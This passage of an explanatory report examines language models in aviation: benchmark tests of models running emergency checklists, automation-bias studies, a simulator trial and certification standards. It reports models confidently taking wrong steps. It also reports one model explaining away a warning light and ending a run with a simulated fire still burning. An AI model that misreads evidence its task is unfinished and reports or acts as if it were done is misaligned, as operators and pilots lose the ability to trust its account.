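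Models also often left out a step in one run of a task but carried it out in another. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs contained 25 such omissions, and in 22 of them the model carried out the step in another run of the same task. The share was above half for ten of the twelve models. A written exam would probably miss this problem, because the model might well answer a question about the step correctly.

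A model's results can vary between runs even when the deliberate randomness is removed from its output. Yuan and colleagues used a low randomness setting, but Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where the model allowed and still saw variation. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on what else the supplier's computers are processing. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents repeated the same kinds of action more reliably than the same order of actions. Order would matter in an electrical fire, where opening the vents is correct once the fire is out but dangerous before then.

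Newer models' results still vary from run to run, according to a larger test on office work such as refunds and insurance claims. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 61.9 percent of single runs, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 22.0 percent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in 58.3 percent of single runs, but it succeeded all 20 times on 46.9 percent of tasks. Sol might be slightly better for a customer who can check the result and try again, but Astra's consistency would be more useful to a pilot with one attempt, provided it could handle the emergency.

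### Good reasons for the wrong action

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs from four models that show their reasoning. The most common label, at 54.4 percent of the failures, was inconsistent execution with no visible explanation. In 39.1 percent, the model gave a reason for doing something that the handbook contradicts. Some of those reasons came up repeatedly in different models.

The Piper's engine fire is the clearest case. Each engine has a cowl flap, a small door that lets cooling air flow out, and the handbook requires the pilot to open the flap on the burning engine. Qwen3.7-max closed it in 11 of its 12 runs, Kimi-K2.6 in 10 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 8, with the explanation that less air would starve the fire. Restricting air is sensible for many fires but wrong for this aircraft.

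In another emergency, one of the Piper's propellers turns too fast. The handbook procedure is to reduce power, adjust the propeller and slow down, while keeping the engine running. Three of the four models shut the engine down in all six of their runs, reasoning that the governor, which controls the propeller's speed, must have failed. In one run, DeepSeek shut down one of the aircraft's two engines when the propeller was at 2,710 revolutions per minute, only 10 above the limit.

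When the Cessna's voltage is too high, its handbook requires the pilot to turn off the first of two switches for the radios and navigation equipment. All four models left that switch on in some runs, because a pilot needs to communicate and navigate. Cessna's checklist already allows for this by having the pilot tune and select the first radio before turning off the second switch, and leave the second switch on in cloud.

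One wrong belief can also lead to several unsafe actions. The first step for an electrical fire in the Cessna is to switch off the standby battery. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned off everything else but left the battery on, writing that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". The simulated fire kept burning, and the warning light was still on all five times the model checked. The model decided that the light might stay on until someone reset the system. It then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the run with the fire still burning.

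Better models seem to make fewer mistakes without a visible reason, but about as many with one. Each failed run could contain several unmet goals or violations. The number without a visible reason fell from 526 for the weakest of the four models to 114 for the strongest, while the number with a visible reason stayed between 117 and 164. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the four, succeeded in 40 percent of runs on the 20 tasks from emergencies where these shared reasons appeared, and in 80 percent on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard.

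Four models are a small sample, and the reasoning a model writes may not fully explain what it does. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who plans to have one model check another. A second model might well catch a forgotten switch, but if it also believed that closing the cowl flap would starve the fire of air, it would approve that step.

### With the handbook available

A major limitation of these results is that the models were told to recall the emergency procedures from their own knowledge, with neither the text nor a tool for looking up a checklist. Cessna tells pilots to memorise the immediate actions, which it prints in bold, but they can read the other steps. The benchmark therefore measures how well models carry out procedures from memory, not how well a system with the handbook would do. Such a system could read "Cowl Flap - OPEN", which might prevent many of the reasoned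 mistakes.

Giving a model the complete written procedure might not prevent it from skipping steps. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models complete written procedures for business tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. They counted a run as following the procedure if the model used at least half of the required tools. Even by that generous standard, the models followed the procedure in only 76 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the model. In a procedure for checking business customers, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs in which it had done none of the required checks.

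Schabert and Peters then released each instruction only after the model reported finishing the previous one. The rate rose to between 95 and 99 percent. But when they required every expected tool, two of the models did slightly worse than before, falling from 87 to 84 percent and from 89 to 83 percent. The three more capable models also became less accurate in their answers, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead. The method's main benefit is that it stops a model from bypassing a procedure altogether. It doesn't ensure that the model completes every step, and in the Cessna a single missing step was enough to keep the fire burning.

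Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) at Stanford built an assistant that does have the manuals. *LeRAAT* connects GPT-4o to a flight simulator for the Airbus A320neo. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the system retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents and adds live instrument readings, the weather and nearby airports. Unlike the models in Yuan and colleagues' test, it only gives advice, and the pilot works the controls.

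Three professional pilots tried the system in two emergencies, a suspected fuel leak and a hydraulic failure just before landing. They liked its suggestions of where to divert, and those who followed its advice finished sooner. But Schlichting and colleagues did not measure how often the advice was correct, and three pilots would be too few to tell. The pilots also asked for NOTAMs, which the system lacked. Because it ranked airports partly by runway length, it could have recommended an airport like Melbourne during the night works for the length of a runway that was mostly closed.

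*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a later, larger trial in a real aircraft. Twenty-four pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with an iPad assistant that searched manuals and once without it. The trial was meant to measure the pilots' workload, their decisions and how well they diagnosed confusing failures. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026. One member of the test team said the flights had helped him understand which information pilots trusted under pressure and what they asked next.

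## Whether people catch the errors

Cade Halle found ChatGPT's wrong frequencies because he had also planned his trip to Arizona by hand, which gave him an independent source. He also had time to compare the two, enough experience to see what was wrong, and a reason to look, since he was trying the chatbot out. If he had lacked any one of these, he might have missed the errors. Human checking of a model's answers sometimes fails, and how often it fails depends on these four conditions.

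Researchers have studied such failures, which they call automation bias, in cockpits since the early 1990s. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a pilot tunes a wrong frequency from a chatbot with the correct chart open beside her. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automation didn't report it, as when a pilot misses a new flight restriction that a chatbot left out of a briefing update.

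### Simulator studies in the 1990s

An early experiment by Mosier and colleagues, from 1992, simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Three-quarters of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

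*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler task that allowed more exact counts. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave six false instructions. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

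| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid reported correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 false instructions | 2.1 (35%) | No instruction to follow |

The students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its false instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking another part of the screen. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

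Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some were told that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these made a measurable difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors to 2.6 out of 6, from 3.8 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. The second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors.

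These percentages come from students doing an artificial task with an aid that failed 12 times in 100, so they can't be applied directly to an airline. But they suggest that a 95 percent catch rate is optimistic. If the staff of the illustrative airline missed errors as often as Skitka's students followed false instructions, the airline would have 2.6 uncaught errors a day instead of 0.2.

### Fluency, time and a good record

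Skitka's students could see when a gauge contradicted the aid, but a language model's answer often appears with nothing to check it against, and its wording gives little indication of whether it is wrong. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people tend to trust fluent, human-sounding answers more, even when they are wrong. Participants in that study missed some errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. It is less certain that fluency itself makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

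Skill helps experts most when an error looks odd to them, and much less when they share the model's mistaken belief. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect called "false confirmation". Experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

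People also check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. For aircraft mechanics, checking an answer can take a lot of work. Ha and colleagues cite a job on an Airbus A320, involving a connector in the anti-skid system, that required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 other documents. A mechanic who is short of time has a strong incentive to accept an AI's short answer without checking it.

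The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, concludes that the effect may depend on the task, and in the false-confirmation study time pressure weakened the bias. Perhaps people in a hurry sometimes ignore the advice along with everything else, but that would do little to help a pilot who also has no time to open the manual.

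After a long run of correct answers, people have little reason to check the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced. Apparently every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

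A good language model would give users a long run of correct answers before its first error. If it gets 2 percent of questions wrong, a new user has an 82 percent chance of seeing ten correct answers first (0.98¹⁰), and will see an average of 49 before the first error. At an error rate of half a percent, the average is 199. As models improve, users will have less experience of catching their errors.

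Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified images by whether they contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. The error rate on those images was 4 percent for people without the AI, 35 percent for people who used it without a warning, and 32 percent for people who had been warned. The warning made more difference in a second phase, where the error rate was 24 percent without a warning and 15 percent with one.

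### A flight manual and a chatbot side by side

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) gave 112 online workers with no flying background nine questions about a real 406-page flight manual. The screen showed the manual on one side and, on the other, a chatbot that retrieved and displayed passages from it. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers. They based 66 percent of their answers on the chatbot alone, 25 percent on both, and 7 percent on the manual alone. Most often they pasted the question into the chat.

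Participants did worst on a question about how long an aircraft takes to turn around at the standard rate. The chatbot often gave the time for a full circle, 360 degrees, instead of 180. Many participants accepted this even when the text in front of them showed "360". They had the source, the time and a financial reason to check, but didn't recognise the error, as a pilot probably would have. They also rated the smallest model about as highly as the largest in most respects, although people who used it gave less accurate answers. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and results from people without flying experience are weak evidence of how crews would do.

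Recent studies with pilots mostly measure things other than whether they catch a model's errors. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) compared how eight pilots performed checklists in a virtual cockpit when given guidance adapted to them, guidance in a random form, or only minimal help. The Stanford and Air Force trial in a Learjet also had other aims. Studies of how many model errors dispatchers, mechanics or controllers catch are hard to find. The closest study for pilots is an experiment in which the wrong answers were accidental.

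### Two take-offs from Telluride

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator tests of LISA, a warning system based on past accidents. The researchers randomly assigned 23 volunteers, mostly private pilots, to LISA or a comparison assistant. The pilots knew they would fly with some kind of AI in scenarios based on real accidents, but not which of the two systems the researchers had developed to solve the problem.

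Each pilot was to fly a Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, out of Telluride, an airport high in the Colorado mountains. The aircraft was at its maximum weight and the temperature was 39°C. In air that hot and thin, it would perform as if it were at about 14,000 feet. A 10-knot wind from the east favoured runway 09, which slopes uphill and points into a closed canyon. Runway 27, the same strip in the other direction, was safer despite the tailwind.

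In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed if they rejected the take-off. In the second, the engine worked, but the pilot had to set the flaps fully up. The aircraft's handbook requires this in those conditions, but it contradicts what most pilots learn in training aircraft. Pilots passed if they reached 14,500 feet in either of two attempts.

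LISA read the simulator's instruments and compared the flight with accident and incident reports. It gave short spoken and written alerts unprompted, such as a warning about runway 09 and a reminder to set the flaps. The comparison assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, which could retrieve material from the aircraft's manuals, flying videos and airport information. Pilots could speak or type questions to it, but didn't have to use it.

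| Scenario | Comparison assistant (11 pilots) | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Partial engine failure | None passed; all 11 took off and crashed | 80% passed |
| Hot take-off with a working engine | 4 passed, 7 crashed (64%) | All passed |

Only two of the eleven comparison pilots used their assistant in the second scenario. It wrongly told both to take off with some flap, and both crashed. Arnold and colleagues call this the first report of a language model's hallucinations contributing to simulated fatal accidents. It is a clear case of false confirmation, because the answer matched what the pilots already believed and settled their doubts.

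Five of the other nine pilots, who didn't use the assistant, also crashed. If the wrong answers had made no difference, there would still have been about a 38 percent chance (21 ÷ 55) that both pilots who asked would be among the seven who crashed. The evidence that the answers contributed to the crashes is therefore the known effect of the flaps, and two cases are too few to estimate how often such an answer would cause a crash.

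The difference between LISA and the comparison assistant is too large to be luck, even with so few pilots. The size of the LISA group is unclear. Subtracting 11 from 23 leaves 12, but 80 percent of 12 is not a whole number. The results leave out pilots who declined to fly, which may explain the mismatch, although declining was safe and arguably a success. If ten LISA pilots flew, the probability of all seven crashes in the second scenario falling in the comparison group by chance would be about 0.3 percent.

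Most of that difference has little to do with factual accuracy. LISA had live engine-speed data and gave a warning without being asked, whereas the comparison assistant had no live data and only answered questions. An assistant that answered every question correctly would still have failed in the first scenario if nobody asked about the engine. The scenarios also closely matched the kind of accident LISA drew on. The experiment is good evidence that short, timely warnings can work better than a chatbot in an emergency, but it provides only anecdotal evidence about wrong answers.

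The planning stage is better evidence of how people check for errors. Every pilot had unlimited time and the 419-page handbook on a tablet, so they could have looked up the correct flap setting before the flight. They were trained to use such a handbook and knew that the scenarios came from accidents. Those who got the flaps wrong apparently had no reason to doubt what they already believed.

### A second reader or a second source

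An airline might have a second person approve each answer to catch errors. Whether that works depends on what the second person reads. As an illustration, suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Sixty look odd to a trained reader, such as a runway length of 3,120 metres at Melbourne. The other forty look right, such as a length of 3,657 metres during the night works or a small flap setting for take-off. A reviewer who reads only the answer might catch 90 percent of the odd errors and 5 percent of the plausible ones. A reviewer who also checks the current manual or notice might catch 95 percent of both, missing the rest by finding the wrong page or misreading a table.

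| Who checks | Odd errors left | Plausible errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads the answer | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| A second person reads the same answer | 0.6 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| The second person opens the manual instead | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The first reader misses 44 percent of the errors. If the second reader independently missed 44 percent of those, about 19 of every 100 errors would get past both. Almost twice as many do, because the first reader has already removed most of the errors that anyone could spot from the wording. The remaining errors look right to both readers for the same reason. The person with the manual can also make mistakes, but a plausible answer doesn't make her more likely to turn to the wrong page. Even if she opened the manual only half the time and otherwise relied on reading the answer, she would miss about 19 of every 100 errors, half as many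 as a colleague who never opened it.

A checker loses some independence if she follows the assistant's own link. If the assistant's search returns the commercial oxygen rule for a private pilot's question, the linked text will match the wrong answer word for word. To check independently, she has to find out for herself which document applies and whether it is current.

### Reasons to expect better

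Crews and controllers already work with fallible tools, and flying is very safe. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work dependably even though their tools are not completely dependable. They know where each tool tends to fail and have workarounds ready. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how controllers continually judge how far to trust their colleagues, institutions and tools, and recommends training controllers in the strengths and limits of any AI they use.

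Staff can learn a tool's weaknesses if its failures follow a pattern. Language models' failures partly do, since the models do worse on obscure frequencies than on common rules, and staff could learn that. It would be harder to learn the weaknesses of a model that leaves out a step in one run and includes it in the next, or that its supplier replaces every few months.

People can also distrust a tool too much. Nine of the eleven comparison pilots at Telluride gave up on their assistant after one scenario, and so avoided its bad advice on flaps. But a new pilot in the LISA group deliberately ignored the assistant's advice, then blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

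An aid that causes new errors can still reduce the total number. Skitka's students handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly with the aid and 83.7 without it. If their success rates when the aid worked and when it failed stayed the same, the aid would improve overall results until it failed on about 20 percent of events. That calculation weights every event equally, but shutting down the wrong engine matters more than missing several gauge readings. In Froma and colleagues' flight-manual experiment, people using the chatbot gave more accurate answers than the chatbot alone, with all three sizes of model. The experiment had no group that used only the manual, so it is unknown whether people would have done better without the chatbot.

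The most promising argument is that better search could lead to more checking. Ha and colleagues cite research showing that mechanics spent 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for information in manuals, and other studies showing that they sometimes didn't read the manual fully. The researchers expect mechanics to be less reluctant to use the manual once the right page is easy to find. If mechanics then read that page, they will be checking the manual on jobs where they would otherwise have skipped it. Pilots may benefit too. *A question-answering system for aircraft pilots' documentation* (2020) reports that a question-answering system for flight manuals helped users more on complex searches than the keyword search pilots had at the time.

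How often people catch errors depends a lot on whether the tool shows them the manual page or writes an answer. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Faster search can help the first group, but many of Froma's participants had "360" in front of them and still gave the wrong time. Ha and colleagues measured how often their system found the right page, but not what mechanics did next. An airline could test this by giving mechanics the same jobs with keyword search, a tool that opens pages, and a tool that writes answers. It could plant a few errors and count how often the mechanics read the manual and how many errors they caught.

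## What aviation already requires of equipment, software and data

People catch only some of a tool's errors, so regulators also require evidence about the tool itself. Engineers wrote the existing standards without language models in mind, but the standards show what requirements equipment, software and data must meet before a crew may rely on them.

### From a failure to a requirement

A company designing a system for a large aeroplane first lists the system's functions and how each could fail. An altitude display, for example, could go blank or show the wrong altitude. Engineers then work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard, allowing for the phase of flight and conditions such as bad weather. A blank screen is usually less serious, because the pilots can see the failure and use another instrument. A wrong altitude that looks normal could lead them to fly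 into a hillside. An assessor would likewise treat a language model's "I don't know" and its confident wrong answer as different failures, although many benchmarks score them the same.

Each failure goes into one of five classes, and its class sets how often it may happen. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988. The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the company must develop the function.

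| Class | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
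| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limits are approximate, and companies don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures. Small aeroplanes have more lenient limits.

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ an hour to an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flying hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 333 years to fly a billion hours.

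For the catastrophic class, the design must keep the probability of failure low and also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA counts several failures as one if the company can't show that they are independent. That would be a problem for a design in which one language model checks another, since both could make the same factual error, like the one about the Piper's cowl flap.

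A company may count on the pilots to deal with a failure only if it verifies that the system gives a sign of the failure, that the pilots will recognise the sign, and that they have a reasonable chance of responding in time. The assessment can then treat their response as successful. The FAA does not ask for a probability of pilot error, because it does not currently consider such estimates feasible.

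Many errors by language models would not meet these conditions. The assistant in the Telluride experiment gave two pilots the wrong flap setting in confident wording, with no sign of an error. A manufacturer could not simply assume that the pilot would check the answer.

### Why software has no failure rate

A pump's maker can use tests and service records to estimate how often pumps wear out and fail. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain mistakes from the start. A program that uses the wrong factor to convert litres to kilograms will make the same error every time that line runs. The risk depends on how often a flight triggers the mistake, which nobody can estimate before the mistake is found.

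The FAA separates failures, in which a part stops working as intended, from errors, such as a mistake in a requirement or a design. Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. A complex system has too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the company follows a plan to find and correct errors while building the system. The worse the possible effect of an error, the more of this work the company must do.

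Software developed to level A therefore has no certified failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Some tables, including one in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, can suggest otherwise because they list a failure rate beside each level. That rate is the limit on how often the aircraft function may fail, while the level describes how carefully the company developed the function's software.

A language model doesn't fit neatly on either side. Its wrong answers come from its design and training, so they are closer to errors than to a worn-out pump. But they can also vary from one run to the next, and testers can count them. An airline might reasonably ask for that count, but it would apply only to questions like those in the test, and it wouldn't supply the evidence that the software standard calls for. (The number of questions needed to demonstrate a very low rate is a further problem.)

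### DO-178C and a language model

DO-178C dates from 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* closely matches the FAA's guidance. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none.

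DO-178C doesn't normally cover airline dispatch software, but the rule for landing on a wet runway is a simple way to show how the standard works. An engineer would first write a requirement: if the aircraft is a jet and the forecast runway is wet or slippery, add 15 percent to the runway length it needs. The team would then link that requirement to the design, code and tests, and link each of those back to the requirement. The team must explain or remove any code that isn't linked to a requirement. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the software must perform its intended functions and no others.

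Reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code, and at higher levels someone other than the author must do more of the checking. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage. The wet-runway rule has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

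| Jet? | Wet? | Slippery? | Add 15 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the type of aircraft, and the answer changes, so the program must be using that condition. The first and third tests show the same for a wet runway, and the third and fourth show the same for a slippery one.

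A language model may also have learned the 15 percent wet-runway rule, but an engineer can't point to the part of the model that contains it. The code that runs a model is fairly short and repeats the same kinds of arithmetic on billions of weights, so a handful of questions could exercise nearly all of the code. High code coverage would be no evidence that the model had learned the rule, because what a model has learned is in the weights.

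| Evidence under DO-178C | Could a language model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Yes for the whole system, such as "use only the manual in force", but not for the individual weights |
| Traceability | No, since nobody can link each weight to a requirement |
| Reviews | Partly: people can review the training data and the answers, but can't read the weights as they would read code |
| Tests based on requirements | Partly: a correct answer to one wording doesn't show that the model will answer another correctly |
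| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve, but uninformative |
| Control of versions | Yes if the company fixes the weights and settings, and no if a supplier can replace them |

The ban on unintended functions may be the hardest requirement for a language model to meet. Unlike a program for landing distances, a general language model can answer questions about oxygen rules, and a tired pilot might ask it one.

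When a company modifies approved software, the FAA expects it to analyse what the change affects and decide which checks to repeat. A changed conversion factor might affect three functions out of a hundred, but retraining a language model can alter all its weights, so its developer would have no clear basis for skipping any test.

If the model only interprets the question, and a conventional program developed to the necessary level does the rest, some of these problems disappear. The designer would still have to show that a mistake by the model couldn't go unnoticed. If the model passed on runway 16 instead of 34, the program would calculate correctly for the wrong runway. Displaying the runway prominently and having the pilot confirm it would help, but only if the pilot checked it. For a model that did more, a manufacturer would need a different kind of evidence, which regulators are trying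 to define in new rules for AI.

### Tools and ground systems

Some tools are never installed on an aircraft but can still introduce errors into one. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C* traces formal tool qualification to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. The detailed requirements are now in a companion document, DO-330. A company must qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required step if it doesn't check the tool's output.

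A team doesn't need to qualify a language model that drafts code if the code then goes through every review and test in DO-178C, because the team isn't relying on the model. The team does need to qualify a model that reviews code if that review replaces a human one.

DO-330 has five levels. The strictest is for a tool that could insert an error into level A software, and the most lenient is for one that could only fail to detect an error. At the most lenient level, the company mainly has to show that the tool meets written requirements for its use, and doesn't have to examine how the tool works internally. A language model with a narrow task might qualify at that level, but would have much more trouble at the strictest level, which requires evidence about how the tool was developed.

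DO-330 doesn't cover an airline's office chatbot, but its test of whether anyone checks a tool's output is useful there too. If a mechanic follows an instruction from an AI maintenance assistant without checking the manual, the airline is relying on unchecked output.

Air traffic software has its own version of DO-178C, called DO-278A, with six assurance levels. AL1 is equivalent to level A and AL6 to level E, while the extra level, AL4, falls between C and D. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management* (2020) includes steps for setting a ground system's level and finding where its evidence falls short of DO-278A. The same transcription program could need different levels in different jobs. An error might have no safety effect if the program is searching old recordings for training examples, but could have a severe one if it is displaying an altitude that a controller uses to keep two aircraft apart.

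### Data integrity

Software standards don't establish that a runway length is correct. Data integrity is the closest existing standard for facts. ICAO's *Aeronautical Information Management* (2018) defines it as the degree of assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origin or last authorised change. ICAO divides data into three classes by how dangerous it would be to use a corrupted value, and it used to set a maximum probability of corruption for each class.

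| Class | Probability that using a corrupted value would put a flight at severe risk | Former limit on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 10⁻³ |
| Essential | Low | 10⁻⁵ |
| Critical | High | 10⁻⁸ |

People still quote these numerical limits, but ICAO's current definitions, in procedures amended up to November 2025, use only words. The numbers are best read as a historical guide to how strict each class was meant to be. ICAO's *Proposals for amendments to Annex 15* (2012) introduced the present wording, and changes to the integrity classes took effect on 14 November 2013, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 37 to Annex 15* (2013). The EU's separate regulation on data quality, number 73/2010, became unnecessary once the general air traffic rules covered the subject (Official Journal of the European Union, 2020).

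Even when they were in force, the limits covered data corrupted in handling, not wrong answers. At 22:40 during the Melbourne works, a database could have held the normal take-off run of 3,657 metres exactly as the airport had supplied it, with perfect integrity, and still have given the wrong answer. A model's 98 percent rate of correct answers can't be compared with a limit of 10⁻⁸ because the two figures measure different things.

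ICAO recommends protecting data with methods such as a cyclic redundancy check. The sender runs a calculation on the data and attaches the result, and the recipient repeats the calculation. If even one digit has changed, the results will almost certainly differ. This works for a NOTAM copied from one computer to another, but not for one that a language model has rewritten in plain English, because even an accurate rewrite changes the text. A system that shows the original notice can keep this protection, but someone has to check that a rewrite has the same meaning.

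Other aspects of data quality relate more closely to factual error. The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) lists seven characteristics: accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The old runway length at Melbourne fails on timeliness. A summary that omits the hours of the works fails on completeness, and an answer from a model's memory fails on traceability because nobody can trace the number to the notice it came from.

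The FAA's guidance is based on DO-200B, a standard for companies that process aeronautical data. Data typically passes from a government publication to a data company, then to the manufacturer of the navigation equipment, and finally to the airline. DO-200B requires companies along the chain to agree on the data quality the next user needs and to control how they receive, change and send the data. A company that complies can get a letter of acceptance from the FAA. The letter covers the company's process, so the FAA doesn't have to approve every update or check every value. A Type 1 letter covers only the processing, while a Type 2 letter also confirms that the data suits particular equipment.

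The checks are stricter where bad data could do more harm, and a database whose errors would have no safety effect doesn't need FAA acceptance. A company with an FAA letter of acceptance must audit itself at least once a year. If it confirms an error that could endanger flights, it must tell its customers and the FAA within 72 hours. A chatbot supplier would find it hard to do the same, because it would have to know which users had received the wrong answer.

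DO-200B also uses DO-330 for tools. A data company that used a language model to copy runway lengths from a government document into a database would have to check the results or qualify the model. ICAO's suggested checks include comparing the data with an independent source and comparing a process's input with its output. Both checks would work on numbers extracted by a model, without anyone having to understand the model.

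The FAA lists its 2016 guidance as active, although RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the target for a revision. The EU certifies such companies as "data services providers", a category included in the air traffic rules as of February 2026 (EUR-Lex, 2026).

### Tablets and the duty to use current data

Most of the new assistants for pilots run on tablets, which aren't part of the aircraft's certified design. Airlines call such a device an electronic flight bag, after the bag of charts and manuals it replaced. The FAA and EASA classify its applications by the harm they could do. A type A application has no safety effect if it malfunctions. A type B application, such as a chart viewer or a landing calculator, can have at most a minor effect. EASA also considers misuse, so people's tendency to trust an application too much is relevant to its classification. An application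 whose failure could have a major effect or worse fits neither type, and its developer would have to seek approval for it as aircraft equipment.

An airline needs its regulator's permission to use these applications in place of paper. The FAA's *General Technical Administrative*, a guide for its inspectors, describes a general process with five phases: the airline makes a request, the airline submits a proposal, inspectors review it, the airline demonstrates that its plan works, and the FAA decides. The demonstration covers the airline's procedures as well as the tablet, including who updates the data, how crews cross-check a result and what they do if the screen goes dark. US private pilots generally don't need this permission and decide for themselves whether to rely on an app.

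Landing calculators are in a category limited to minor effects, even though a wrong distance can send an aircraft off a runway. That classification makes sense only if other safeguards catch the errors. For example, the airline compares the calculator's results with the flight manual, and two pilots enter the figures separately and compare the answers. These safeguards didn't help at Melbourne, because the calculators worked correctly on the wrong choice of runway. Replacing the calculator with a language model would weaken the safeguards further. Checking the model's answer against the manual once wouldn't guarantee the same answer later, and two pilots who asked the same model could get the same mistake.

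Using an approved application doesn't transfer responsibility to its supplier. The FAA holds the end user of aeronautical data ultimately responsible for ensuring that the data is good enough for its purpose, although buying from an accepted supplier meets part of that duty. Under US rules, an airline dispatcher must give the captain all available current information on airport conditions that could affect safety (14 CFR 121.601). Mechanics must follow the manufacturer's current maintenance instructions or another method acceptable to the FAA (14 CFR 43.13), and repair stations must keep their documents current and within reach during the work (14 CFR 145.109).

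None of these rules forbids asking a chatbot where to look. But a mechanic who installs a part using a chatbot's torque figure needs the current manual or other acceptable data to support that figure, even if it is correct.

### One landing distance, three uses

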